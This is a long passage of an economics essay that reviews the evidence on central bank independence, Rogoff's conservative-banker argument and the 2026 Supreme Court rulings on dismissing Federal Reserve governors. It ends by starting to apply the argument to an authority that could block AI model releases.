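The bond market's reaction to Britain's 1997 reform concerns one country and measures what investors expected, not how much inflation followed. Economists have also compared inflation across many countries whose central banks differ in independence. Most of these studies test only whether independence lowers inflation. For Rogoff's argument to hold, inflation must also have fallen because the bankers disliked it more than the public did. Independence could lower inflation without this difference, for example if officials share the public's goals but follow a target, or if they aren't tempted to inflate.

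### Central bank laws and average inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to the average level or variability of growth or unemployment. These results fit the theory of excess inflation.

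To study more countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read central bank charters in force between 1950 and 1989 in up to 72 countries. They scored 16 features of each charter from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into an index. The features cover how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who has the final word on monetary policy, which objectives the charter sets, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Lending matters because a central bank that has to finance the government does so by creating money.

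Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. A difference of 0.16 in the index of legal independence, which is typical for rich countries, was associated with inflation about 1 percentage point lower. Developing countries showed no such relationship. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation in the world, although their central banks had more legal independence than most.

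In developing countries, Cukierman and colleagues found that how often the governor was replaced predicted inflation better than the central bank's legal independence did. They estimated that a country's inflation would rise from 10 percent to about 21 percent if it replaced its governor every two years instead of every five. But governors may also lose their jobs because inflation is high. When they compared each decade with the one before, they found that high turnover predicted later inflation and that high inflation predicted later turnover, so the relationship seems to run both ways.

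Some rich countries are exceptions too. Japan had low inflation even though its central bank was, by law, one of the least independent. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to its Ministry of Finance, which strongly disliked inflation and had great influence over the bank. Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, argues that the correlation is not statistically robust and that the records of the Bank of Japan and the Federal Reserve contradict it.

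The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists further objections. Researchers have to use judgement to turn legal wording into numbers. Many samples mix periods of fixed and flexible exchange rates. The inflation averages that Alesina and Summers used cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. For much of that time, the countries in their sample fixed their currencies to the dollar, which left their central banks little freedom to choose an inflation rate, whatever the law allowed. The most serious objection is that independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, and that something else about a country may produce both.

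### Whether something else explains both

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested whether central bank independence lowered inflation, using data on 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. In the 18 richest, before other causes were considered, a score 0.16 higher on the independence index was associated with inflation about 1.2 points lower. When they added other possible causes, including past inflation, political instability, imports, income and government debt, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. In the poorer countries, more independence went with higher inflation.

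They found that other features of a country mattered more than central bank independence. Countries that import a lot had lower inflation, perhaps because their governments gain less from surprise inflation, which weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive. Countries that began the period with large debts had higher inflation, as expected if governments use inflation to raise revenue.

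For rich countries, however, this is weak evidence against independence. Campillo and Miron estimated ten numbers from 18 observations, so their margin of error easily includes the original estimate of 1.2 points. They also controlled for average inflation from 1948 to 1972. If independent central banks had already kept inflation low in those years, this control would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

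Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, proposes that the financial sector's political influence explains both central bank independence and low inflation. Banks and other financial firms tend to dislike inflation, and where they are politically effective, they obtain an independent central bank and protect it when it raises interest rates. In this account, a government that grants independence without such support will gain little from it, because nobody will defend the bank once reducing inflation starts to raise unemployment.

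Posen could not observe the political strength of the financial sector directly, so he estimated it from four features of a country. He expected the sector to be stronger where:

- banks may combine several kinds of financial business, which gives them common interests
- an agency other than the central bank supervises them, so they have fewer reasons to quarrel with it
- the country is a federation
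- its legislature has few parties.

In 17 OECD countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, a typical increase in Posen's measure of financial-sector opposition to inflation was associated with more legal central bank independence and with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. When Posen controlled for this opposition, the index of legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

The result is less decisive than it looks. If the financial sector lowers inflation by securing an independent central bank, a country could not remove that independence and keep the low inflation. Legal wording is also a poor measure of how independent a bank is in practice, and Posen's measure may do better in the regression partly because it captures this. His estimates are also consistent with legal independence reducing inflation by about 0.8 points for the same difference of 0.16, which is close to what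 Cukierman and colleagues found.

Campillo and Miron used Posen's data and found that financial opposition to inflation explained little of the difference in inflation across countries. Federalism and the number of parties could also affect inflation in ways unrelated to banks. The evidence that financial opposition leads to both central bank independence and low inflation is therefore mixed, but another common cause is still possible. A country whose people detest inflation may create an independent central bank, and might have had low inflation without one.

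### What happened when countries changed their laws

Comparing each country before and after a reform removes the influence of national traits that stay the same, such as a long-standing dislike of inflation. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) did this for reforms between 1972 and 2005. For all countries together, they found a modest fall in inflation that could have been due to chance.

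They then divided countries by how tightly other institutions, such as legislatures and courts, constrained their political leaders. They expected reform to do little where constraints were strong, because those governments seldom inflated much anyway. Where constraints were weak, a leader could ignore the new law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995 and made controlling inflation the bank's only objective, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy.

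The results mostly fit this expectation. Among countries that reformed, those with intermediate constraints had a large estimated fall in inflation, equivalent to going from 20 percent to about 7.5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues found no fall where constraints were strong. The difference between intermediate and weak constraints is less certain, because many of their tests could not distinguish the two groups.

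Where reform reduced inflation, government spending tended to rise. This has been called a seesaw effect. Politicians still want to reward supporters, so when they can no longer use the central bank to do it, they look for another way. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991. A few years later, President Ernesto Samper was fighting to stay in office after a scandal over drug money in his campaign. Commentators at the time thought he was raising public spending, including teachers' pay, to keep political support, while the central bank kept money tight.

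Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations rather than proof of cause, because governments often make central banks independent as part of a wider programme against inflation. Argentina, for example, tied its currency to the dollar shortly before it reformed its central bank, and inflation had already begun to fall by the time of the reform.

A newer study covers many more reforms. The economist Davide Romelli built an index of central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, which records 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, use this index to estimate how inflation changes in the years after a reform. They find that raising the index from 0.25 to 0.75 eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 in developing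 ones.

Few countries have made a change that large. Among advanced economies, the average index rose from 0.49 in the 1980s to 0.77 in recent years, which at the estimated rates would lower long-run inflation by about 2 percentage points. Among developing economies, it rose from 0.49 to 0.66, which would lower inflation by about 3.5 points. Both reductions are worthwhile, but inflation in rich countries has fallen by much more than 2 points since the early 1980s, so most of that fall must have other causes.

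The estimates also depend on how persistent inflation is. The effect in the first year is about a third of the final effect. The rest builds up over about ten years, because low inflation in one year tends to bring low inflation the next. Athanasopoulos and colleagues suggest that people need time to find out whether a new law means anything. The effect is therefore slower than in the running example, where wage-setters know the banker's preferences before they sign a contract.

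They try to establish cause by predicting each country's independence from its own past laws, its neighbours' laws and whether it recently had an International Monetary Fund loan programme. They get similar results when they use only this predicted part of independence to explain inflation. This method helps if a country reformed because of its own inflation, but less so if neighbouring countries were fighting inflation at the same time, or if the Fund required budget cuts along with a new central bank law.

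The finding for developing countries reverses the one from 1992. This may be partly because more than half of the reforms in developing countries have happened since 2010, after the older studies ended. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* likewise concludes that independence explains much more of the fall in inflation in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. Several other recent studies find only a weak link between independence and inflation in advanced economies since 2000, by which time most already had independent central banks and low inflation.

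### Political pressure on central banks

A central bank's actual independence can change while the law stays the same. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, measured this for the United States by searching presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 for meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. He found more than 800, including 160 for Richard Nixon and six for Bill Clinton.

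Presidents may talk to the Federal Reserve for innocent reasons, such as seeking advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore focuses on late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Nixon met the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year. Burns, a friend and fellow Republican, reportedly gave in.

Drechsel uses a statistical model of how these contacts move with interest rates, prices and output. He defines a burst of political pressure as an event in which contacts increase, interest rates fall and prices begin to rise, and he requires such an event to be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, usually raises prices by about 7 percent over the next ten years, with no clear benefit to output or unemployment.

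Drechsel assumes, rather than finds, that prices rise at first. The data show that the increase is large and lasting and that output does not rise with it. The United States also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which might explain the inflation instead. But when Drechsel looked for a general inflationary event in 1971 without using the data on contacts, prices rose only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s gave results similar to those from Nixon alone.

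Drechsel also finds that an ordinary, unexpected cut in interest rates raises output, while a cut made under political pressure does not. The running example has the same contrast between a surprise and a change that everyone expects. In his data, political pressure raises expected inflation much more than an ordinary rate cut does, but only after a long delay, which suggests that people are slower to understand what is happening than the wage-setters in the model.

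Turkey between 2019 and 2023 is a more extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who argued that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. In the last four months of 2021, the bank cut its main interest rate from 19 to 14 percent while inflation was rising. Annual inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. After the May 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed new officials who raised interest rates sharply.

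Energy prices were rising everywhere in 2022, but very few countries had inflation close to Turkey's. The episode is therefore good evidence that removing a central bank's independence in practice can be disastrous. It is weaker evidence for time inconsistency, because Erdoğan said he believed lower interest rates would reduce inflation. An independent bank might have helped mainly by preventing a mistake rather than by guarding against the temptation to inflate.

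### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation rose sharply after the pandemic in countries with very independent central banks, including the United States, Britain and the euro countries. This is consistent with Rogoff's argument, in which the central banker lets inflation rise after a bad supply shock, but by less than a banker with the public's preferences would.

Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies which found that central bank independence, inflation targets and exchange rate arrangements had no significant effect on inflation in the decades before the pandemic. The general quality of a country's institutions did have a significant effect. How much inflation rose in 2022 depended mainly on how much a country imported from Russia, probably because of natural gas, and on how fast its economy had grown after the pandemic.

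An effect of independence is hard to detect among advanced economies in 2022, because nearly all of them had largely independent central banks by then. The countries that use the euro share one central bank, so differences in monetary policy cannot explain why their inflation rates differed widely that year. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the surge came largely from energy and the recovery, but little evidence about what would have happened if elected politicians had set interest rates.

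### Whether strict bankers were the reason

The usual indexes of central bank independence don't separate a bank's independence from its dislike of inflation. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that most of them give a bank a higher score if its charter requires it to concentrate on stable prices, so a bank can count as more independent because it is stricter about inflation. They say this makes the correlation between independence and low inflation almost true by definition, though a strict charter doesn't guarantee strict policy.

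The running example suggests what to look for instead. It gives different predictions depending on why delegation works.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Variance of inflation | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician who cannot see the shock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Politician or official with the public's weight, who can see it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same official with a contract or target | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
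| Best conservative central banker | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.71 |

If governments that see the shocks delegate to conservative bankers, inflation should become lower and steadier while output becomes less steady. A contract or target should lower average inflation without changing how much inflation or output varies. If the main benefit is better information, output should become steadier and average inflation should stay the same.

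Countries with independent central banks do not generally have less stable output. Alesina and Summers found no such pattern, and Debelle and Fischer found that countries with steadier inflation between 1960 and 1992 also tended to have steadier growth, though this result depended on including Greece. Many economists therefore called central bank independence a free lunch. If they are right, independent central bankers may not be conservative in Rogoff's sense, since he expected a conservative banker to make output less stable.

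However, the comparison assumes that every country faces shocks of the same size. Suppose a country with a conservative banker faces shocks with a variance of 2 instead of 4. The variance of inflation is then 0.24 and the variance of output 0.85, both lower than in a country with an ordinary banker and the larger shocks. The conservative banker still makes output less stable than it could be, but we can't see this by comparing the two countries. Debelle and Fischer think something like this is happening. Countries with independent central banks probably have more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks, and their central banks probably have better researchers.

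Germany and the United States are a closer comparison because both had independent central banks, though the Bundesbank was known as the stricter one. Between 1960 and 1992 their economies grew at the same average rate. Germany had lower and steadier inflation, but the variance of its growth was about 60 percent higher. Rogoff's model predicts this trade-off, although two countries can differ for many other reasons.

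Recessions provide another test, because a conservative banker does less to support output after a bad shock, so output should fall further. Debelle and Fischer found that output losses in recessions since 1962 were larger, on average, in countries with more independent central banks. The difference remained after they controlled for initial inflation and several features of the labour market. This is probably the best evidence that independent central banks have been more conservative.

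They also calculated sacrifice ratios, which measure how much output a country loses for each point by which it reduces inflation.

| Country and period | Output lost (percent of a year's GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Sacrifice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969–71 | 6.29 | 2.14 | 2.94 |
| United States, 1974–76 | 9.56 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| United States, 1980–84 | 16.20 | 8.83 | 1.83 |
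| United States, 1989–93 | 6.05 | 2.03 | 2.98 |
| Germany, 1965–67 | 6.22 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
| Germany, 1973–77 | 11.20 | 4.23 | 2.64 |
| Germany, 1981–86 | 21.20 | 5.95 | 3.56 |

Reducing inflation did not take a smaller loss of output in Germany, and in the 1980s Germany lost nearly twice as much output per percentage point as the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a central bank's reputation for strictness leads to lower wage demands. If German workers and employers had believed the Bundesbank's promise of lower inflation, they would have agreed on smaller raises, and output need not have fallen so far.

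Strictness alone does not explain the higher ratio either. In the running example, each point of unexpectedly low inflation reduces output by 1 whoever is in charge, so a strict banker accepts a larger total loss but not a larger loss per point. One possible explanation is that prices and wages respond less to monetary policy where inflation has long been low. Germany began the 1980s episode with inflation of about 6 percent, compared with about 12 percent in the United States.

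Debelle and Fischer conclude that the Bundesbank had more credibility in financial markets than in labour markets, and that independent central banks have to keep acting tough to prove that they are. The British evidence from 1997 came from bond prices, but the benefit in Rogoff's model comes from wage setters, who may have been harder to convince.

One of a few attempts to measure conservatism more directly is the part of Cukierman and colleagues' index that records how much priority a charter gives to stable prices, which they describe as the strength of its "conservative bias" in Rogoff's sense. This measure added nothing significant to their explanation of inflation. In industrial countries, nearly all of the index's predictive power came from the limits on lending to the government. That suggests independence worked by stopping governments from financing themselves with new money, which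 would lower inflation even if the banker had the same preferences as the public.

The test is limited because few charters in the sample made stable prices the overriding aim, and a bank's leaders may not want what its charter requires. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried counting only reforms that made low inflation the bank's sole objective. These reforms lowered inflation in the same group of countries as reforms in general. The researchers did not report whether a sole objective worked better than a mixed one, a comparison needed to test Rogoff's argument.

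Posen's work suggests that conservative central bankers might come from the financial sector. Financial firms supply candidates for governor, hire former officials and are the main outside source of advice on monetary policy. Career concerns could then make a governor strict on inflation. But Posen measured countries' political and financial systems rather than the careers or opinions of individual governors, so his results cannot show that the governors were stricter than the public. If most people in a country dislike inflation as much as bankers do, a governor from a bank would not be a biased expert.

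### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Together, the studies make it likely that independence lowers inflation somewhat, especially where governments had been inflating heavily and could not simply ignore the law. It is much less clear whether the bankers' own preferences contributed much to this effect, and better evidence would have to vary one factor at a time.

A change of governor under an unchanged law would isolate the effect of the governor's preferences. If a noticeably stricter governor takes over, then under Rogoff's argument expected inflation should fall before the new governor makes any decisions, and output should fall more after each bad supply shock than it did under the previous governor. If independence works through the law or the target, a new governor should make little difference. The head of a small country's central bank would be a better case than Jens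 Weidmann, who held one seat among many, provided the government did not change at the same time.

The opposite comparison would change the law and keep the same people. Suppose a government gives its existing central bankers the power to set interest rates, after they have already published advice on what the rates should be. If inflation then moves as that advice implied, their new authority made the difference. Testing whether they are biased would also require measuring what the public wants, perhaps by asking people how much unemployment they would accept to lower inflation by a percentage point. Most studies of independence have no such measure, so they cannot tell whether low inflation came from strict central bankers or from a public that wanted it.

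Economists could also compare how central banks respond to the same shock, rather than how much output varies in general. The 2022 rise in energy prices is a good candidate because a country's dependence on imported gas roughly measures how hard it was hit. Among countries hit equally hard, those with conservative central bankers should have had less inflation and a larger fall in output. Those with a contract or target and an official who weighs inflation against output as the public does should have had lower inflation before the shock but the same response to it. Euro members would count as one observation, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from countries with their own currencies.

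## Who may choose the bias, and whether independence lasts

Even conclusive evidence that independence lowers inflation would not settle how much unemployment a country should risk to keep inflation low. In the running example, somebody has to choose λ_B, the banker's weight on output. Economists can work out the consequences of each value, but those consequences do not determine whose losses should count most.

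### The objection to experts weighing jobs against prices

Joseph Stiglitz, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, set out the democratic objection in *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998). High interest rates put some people out of work, and most of them do not own bonds. How much unemployment to risk for lower inflation is therefore a value judgement that helps some people and hurts others, and experts have no special claim to make it. Stiglitz also complained that central banks listen to people from finance far more than to workers. In a 2013 lecture in India, he argued that no public institution is truly independent, since all of them answer to somebody, and that the only question is to whom.

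Everyone in Rogoff's model has the same preferences, so this conflict cannot arise in it. Suppose a third of the public puts a weight of 2 on output, perhaps because their jobs are insecure, and the other two thirds put a weight of 1/2 on it. The average weight is still 1, so the average losses are the same as before.

| Who sets inflation | Loss for the insecure third | Loss for the other two thirds | Average loss |
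|---|---|---|---|
| Official with the average weight (λ_B = 1) | 6.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Banker the insecure third would choose (λ_B about 0.81) | 5.90 | 2.57 | 3.68 |
| Best conservative on average (λ_B about 0.53) | 6.18 | 2.12 | 3.47 |
| Banker the other two thirds would choose (λ_B about 0.32) | 6.93 | 1.99 | 3.63 |
| Official with the average weight and Walsh's contract | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

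Both groups want a banker stricter than they are, because excess inflation hurts them both, but they disagree about how strict. The insecure third are slightly worse off under the conservative banker who is best on average than under an official with the average weight, and much worse off under the banker the majority prefers. So in this example Stiglitz has a good objection to letting economists pick the banker, but not to delegation itself.

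The contract reduces each group's loss by 1.00, because it removes excess inflation without changing the response to shocks. A government worried about who loses from delegation therefore has reason to prefer a target or a contract to an unusually strict appointee. Somebody still has to choose the official's weight on output, but the official no longer needs to be harsher in recessions than the average citizen would be.

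Dan Katz and Stephen Miran object on different grounds. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* (2024), a paper for the Manhattan Institute, they argue that the Federal Reserve's insulation has encouraged groupthink and policy mistakes, and that its officials should be accountable to voters through elected officials. They would let the president dismiss members of its Board of Governors at will and would shorten the governors' terms from 14 years to eight.

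Katz and Miran's plan would also limit how much control the president gains from the power to dismiss governors. The committee that sets interest rates has twelve votes, seven for the governors and five for presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. The plan would give all twelve regional presidents a vote at every meeting and let state governors choose the regional banks' boards. The president could then replace all seven Fed governors and still control only seven of the 19 votes. If Congress adopted only the power of dismissal, the president would control seven of twelve. Miran became a Fed governor in September 2025, while on leave from his job as the president's chief economic adviser.

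The objection also has a constitutional version, which does not depend on evidence about inflation. Justice Clarence Thomas makes it in his dissent in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court case about whether the president could dismiss the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. He writes that the framers chose government by the people over rule by unaccountable experts, whether or not the experts would run the economy better.

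### Voters who tie their own hands

The usual reply is that voters may sensibly put some choices out of their own reach, as they do when they adopt a constitution or set up independent courts. The majority opinion in *Cook* gives an early American example. The Continental Congress had printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency was almost worthless. According to the Supreme Court, Congress realised that it would have to "tie its own hands", and in 1781 it created the Bank of North America under directors who answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton later defended a similar design for the First Bank of the United States, arguing that private directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

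This reply works well when the people who bind themselves also live with the result, but it is weaker when many years separate the decision from its effects. Cook's present term began after the Senate confirmed her in 2023 and runs until 2038, so one president and one Senate chose an official who could serve through four later presidential elections. Long terms make it harder for politicians to interfere, but today's voters may then live under a bias that an earlier majority chose.

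Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tries to say when such an arrangement is legitimate. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he argues that a legislature should give an insulated agency authority only if several conditions hold. The main ones are:

- the legislature can state a goal clearly enough for people to check whether the agency has met it
- the public's preferences about that goal are fairly stable
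- politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue it themselves
- there is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work
- the agency will not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker also wants the legislature to decide in advance what happens in an emergency that the agency's mandate does not cover. Like Rogoff, he bases the case for insulation on the difficulty of keeping promises. He does not think expertise is enough to justify insulation, because a government can take expert advice in public and still decide for itself, as Britain's did before 1997.

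Ordinary interest rate policy meets most of these conditions, but the last one is hard to apply because interest rates always affect who gains and who loses. It has to mean that elected politicians have already made the major choices. An official pursuing a published target meets that condition. A banker whom the government chose for an unusual dislike of inflation meets it less well, because nobody has written down how much extra unemployment that dislike may cause. A defender of Rogoff could answer that elected politicians knowingly choose the bias when they make the appointment. This is a fair answer if they discuss the candidate's strictness openly and can choose again fairly soon.

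### Who sets the goal in law

Britain comes closest to Tucker's standard. The law makes stable prices the Bank of England's main objective for monetary policy. The Treasury, which sets the inflation target each year, has changed the number once, in December 2003, when it replaced a target of 2.5 percent on one price index with 2 percent on another. New Zealand's governments have changed their central bank's goals more often. They widened the target range from 0–2 percent to 0–3 percent in 1996 and raised its lower end to 1 percent in 2002. A Labour-led government added employment as an objective in 2018, and a National-led one removed it in 2023.

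A treaty makes stable prices the main objective of the European Central Bank and forbids governments from giving the bank instructions. The treaty doesn't give a figure for stable prices, so the bank has set its own. In 1998 it defined them as inflation below 2 percent, in 2003 it changed this to "below, but close to" 2 percent, and in 2021 it adopted a plain 2 percent target. Every member state of the European Union would have to ratify a change to the treaty, so voters in one country cannot alter the objective even if nearly all of them want to.

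In the United States, Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but not how to weigh these goals. The Federal Reserve chose a 2 percent inflation target in 2012 without a vote in Congress. Also without a vote, it announced in 2020 that it would aim for inflation somewhat above 2 percent after periods below it, and dropped that policy in 2025.

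The Bank of England has instrument independence but little goal independence, while the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank have a good deal of both. Stiglitz's objection is therefore strongest against the Federal Reserve, whose officials decide how much weight to give employment relative to inflation. It is weaker against the Bank of England, although the Bank's committee still decides how quickly to bring inflation back to the target after a shock, and a slower return usually preserves more jobs.

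### Powers to override

Canada, Britain and New Zealand have also given their governments an explicit power to override the central bank. Canada's came out of a long dispute between the government and the governor of its central bank, James Coyne, over who was responsible for monetary policy. In 1961 the government introduced a bill to declare Coyne's post vacant. The House of Commons passed it and the Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the government should have final authority over monetary policy and should have to exercise it publicly. Parliament wrote that principle into law in 1967.

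| Country and date of law | What the government may do | Conditions | Known uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1967 | Give the governor a specific written directive on monetary policy | Consultation with the governor, cabinet approval, a stated period and immediate publication | None |
| New Zealand, 1989 | Replace stable prices with another economic objective | A public order lasting up to 12 months, which the government can renew | None |
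| Britain, 1998 | Give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy | "Extreme economic circumstances", approval by both houses of Parliament within 28 days and a limit of three months | None |

New Zealand's override power lets the government change the bank's goal but leaves the bank to choose interest rates, while the other two let the government dictate policy. Canada's is the broadest, because a disagreement is enough to justify using it. But Canadians generally expect a governor who received a directive to resign, and the government would have to explain both the directive and the resignation to voters and bondholders. Lohmann's model requires this kind of penalty, and in it an override can influence policy without ever being used.

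An override answers part of the democratic objection, since elected politicians have the final say and everyone can see them use it. The United States has no override. A president who wants lower interest rates has to persuade the Federal Reserve, get Congress to change the law, or replace the officials who vote on rates. This may be one reason American disputes about monetary policy turn into disputes about personnel.

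### Whether the government can lift the veil

The running example shows how durable independence must be to answer the referees who called Rogoff's central bank a mere veil. Suppose wage-setters think the government might take over after they sign their contracts, with a probability that doesn't depend on the shock.

| Chance of a takeover | Expected inflation | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
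| None | 0.53 | 3.47 |
| One in four | 0.63 | 3.56 |
| One in two | 0.73 | 3.67 |
| Certain | 1.00 | 4.00 |

If the chance of a takeover is one in four, the public still gets more than four fifths of the benefit of appointing the best conservative. Independence that usually lasts is therefore worth having. The referees' objection is right only if a takeover is nearly certain.

American history only partly supports Rogoff's answer that legislatures are too slow to revoke a central bank's independence in time. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, refusing "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful". He easily won re-election, and the country had no central bank for almost 80 years. Delay worked against the Second Bank because its charter would expire unless Congress and the president renewed it, whereas a slow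 or divided Congress protects the Federal Reserve, whose charter has no expiry date.

Rogoff's answer concerns legislatures, but a president can issue a dismissal letter within hours. On August 20, 2025, housing official William Pulte published a letter accusing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had described two homes as her main residence to get better loans. Cook denies wrongdoing. President Donald Trump called for her resignation the same day and wrote to dismiss her five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. The law allows a president to dismiss a governor only "for cause", and Cook sued.

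A judge blocked the dismissal on September 9, and Cook has kept her seat since. The courts have caused the delay that Rogoff expected from Congress, and it has now lasted more than 15 months, longer than many wage agreements. Trump has also been trying to replace only one of seven governors, so even a quick success would not have given him control of interest rates.

### Two rulings on the same day

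The Supreme Court decided Cook's case on June 29, 2026, along with one about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had fired two of the commission's members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed a president to fire commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

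In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. In their view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties. The commission does this by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them for penalties.

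The Supreme Court also raises the democratic objection in its opinion. It argues that the people should know whom to blame and whom to fire when officials use power badly. It adds that shielding an agency from the president does not free it from politics, since the agency often becomes more obedient to Congress instead.

Dozens of agencies run by boards or commissions have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but most of the others will struggle to distinguish themselves from it. The Supreme Court's reasoning leaves more room for independence in bodies that advise but have no power over private parties. The Court says Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and it distinguishes investigating and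 informing from enforcing the law.

In *Cook*, five justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve. They held that its governors' protection from dismissal is constitutional because it continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks, in which politicians did not control monetary policy. Courts may review a dismissal and keep the governor in office while they review it. The governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Trump's social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet this standard.

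The Supreme Court did not define "cause". It rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough, and Cook's view that conduct before taking office can never count. It requires a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the accusation really shows unfitness or is an excuse to install someone more agreeable. The Court argued that if any past misstep were enough, a governor would keep that in mind when voting. A president could then influence policy by threatening dismissal, without the published order that an override in Canada or Britain requires.

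The limits of the exception are just as unclear. According to a footnote, the ruling does not let Congress give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett asks in her dissent whether all the Fed's existing powers, including regulating private banks, are close enough to monetary policy. She also asks whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies, and finds the ruling in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

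The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that other agencies may need a founding-era precedent. A new body with power over private companies would probably struggle to find one. Congress might not be able to avoid this problem by giving the new task to the Federal Reserve, because of the footnote.

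Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases, so the general rule and its one exception look fragile as a combination. The Federal Reserve's position is stronger than a 5–4 vote implies, because only one of the four dissenters, Thomas, argued that its governors' protection is unconstitutional. The other three objected mainly that the majority had decided too much too soon.

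### The position in December 2026

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure, and he has. On October 9 the White House set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. The name recalls a panel that President William Howard Taft convened before removing two officials. The majority in *Cook* mentioned that panel as more than the law requires. The committee's three members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his pick for labor secretary.

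In October, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that Cook's lawyers had called the committee biased. Prosecutors had not charged her at that point. On November 6, both sides asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). On November 17, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that she would not appear and that the committee had reserved the right to hold her absence against her. The hearing is due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

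If Trump dismisses her again, she can return to court, and judges will have to decide what "cause" means. A narrow definition would leave the Federal Reserve about as secure as it was before 2025. If an unproven accusation about a governor's private affairs counts as cause, a determined president could probably find grounds against several governors, and wage-setters would have reason to think a takeover much more likely.

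Presidents can also change monetary policy by filling vacancies, without dismissing anyone. One of the seven governors' terms ends every two years, and Kevin Warsh has already replaced Jerome Powell as chairman. Rogoff expected politicians to keep choosing strict bankers, but a president who wants low interest rates now, and gives little weight to what wage-setters will expect later, has little reason to do so. If such a president appointed less strict governors, there would be no dismissal for a court to review, and excess inflation would rise.

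## The case for a safety-leaning authority over AI risk

Rogoff's argument can apply wherever people act on what they expect an official to decide later, as wage-setters do. AI developers similarly choose how much to spend on safety before anyone decides whether they may sell the finished model. If they expect a lenient decision, they have less reason to spend.

A safety-leaning authority is one whose members put more weight on avoiding AI catastrophe, relative to AI's benefits, than the public does. The case for letting it block releases is that developers would make their models safer to avoid being blocked.

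### A release decision in numbers

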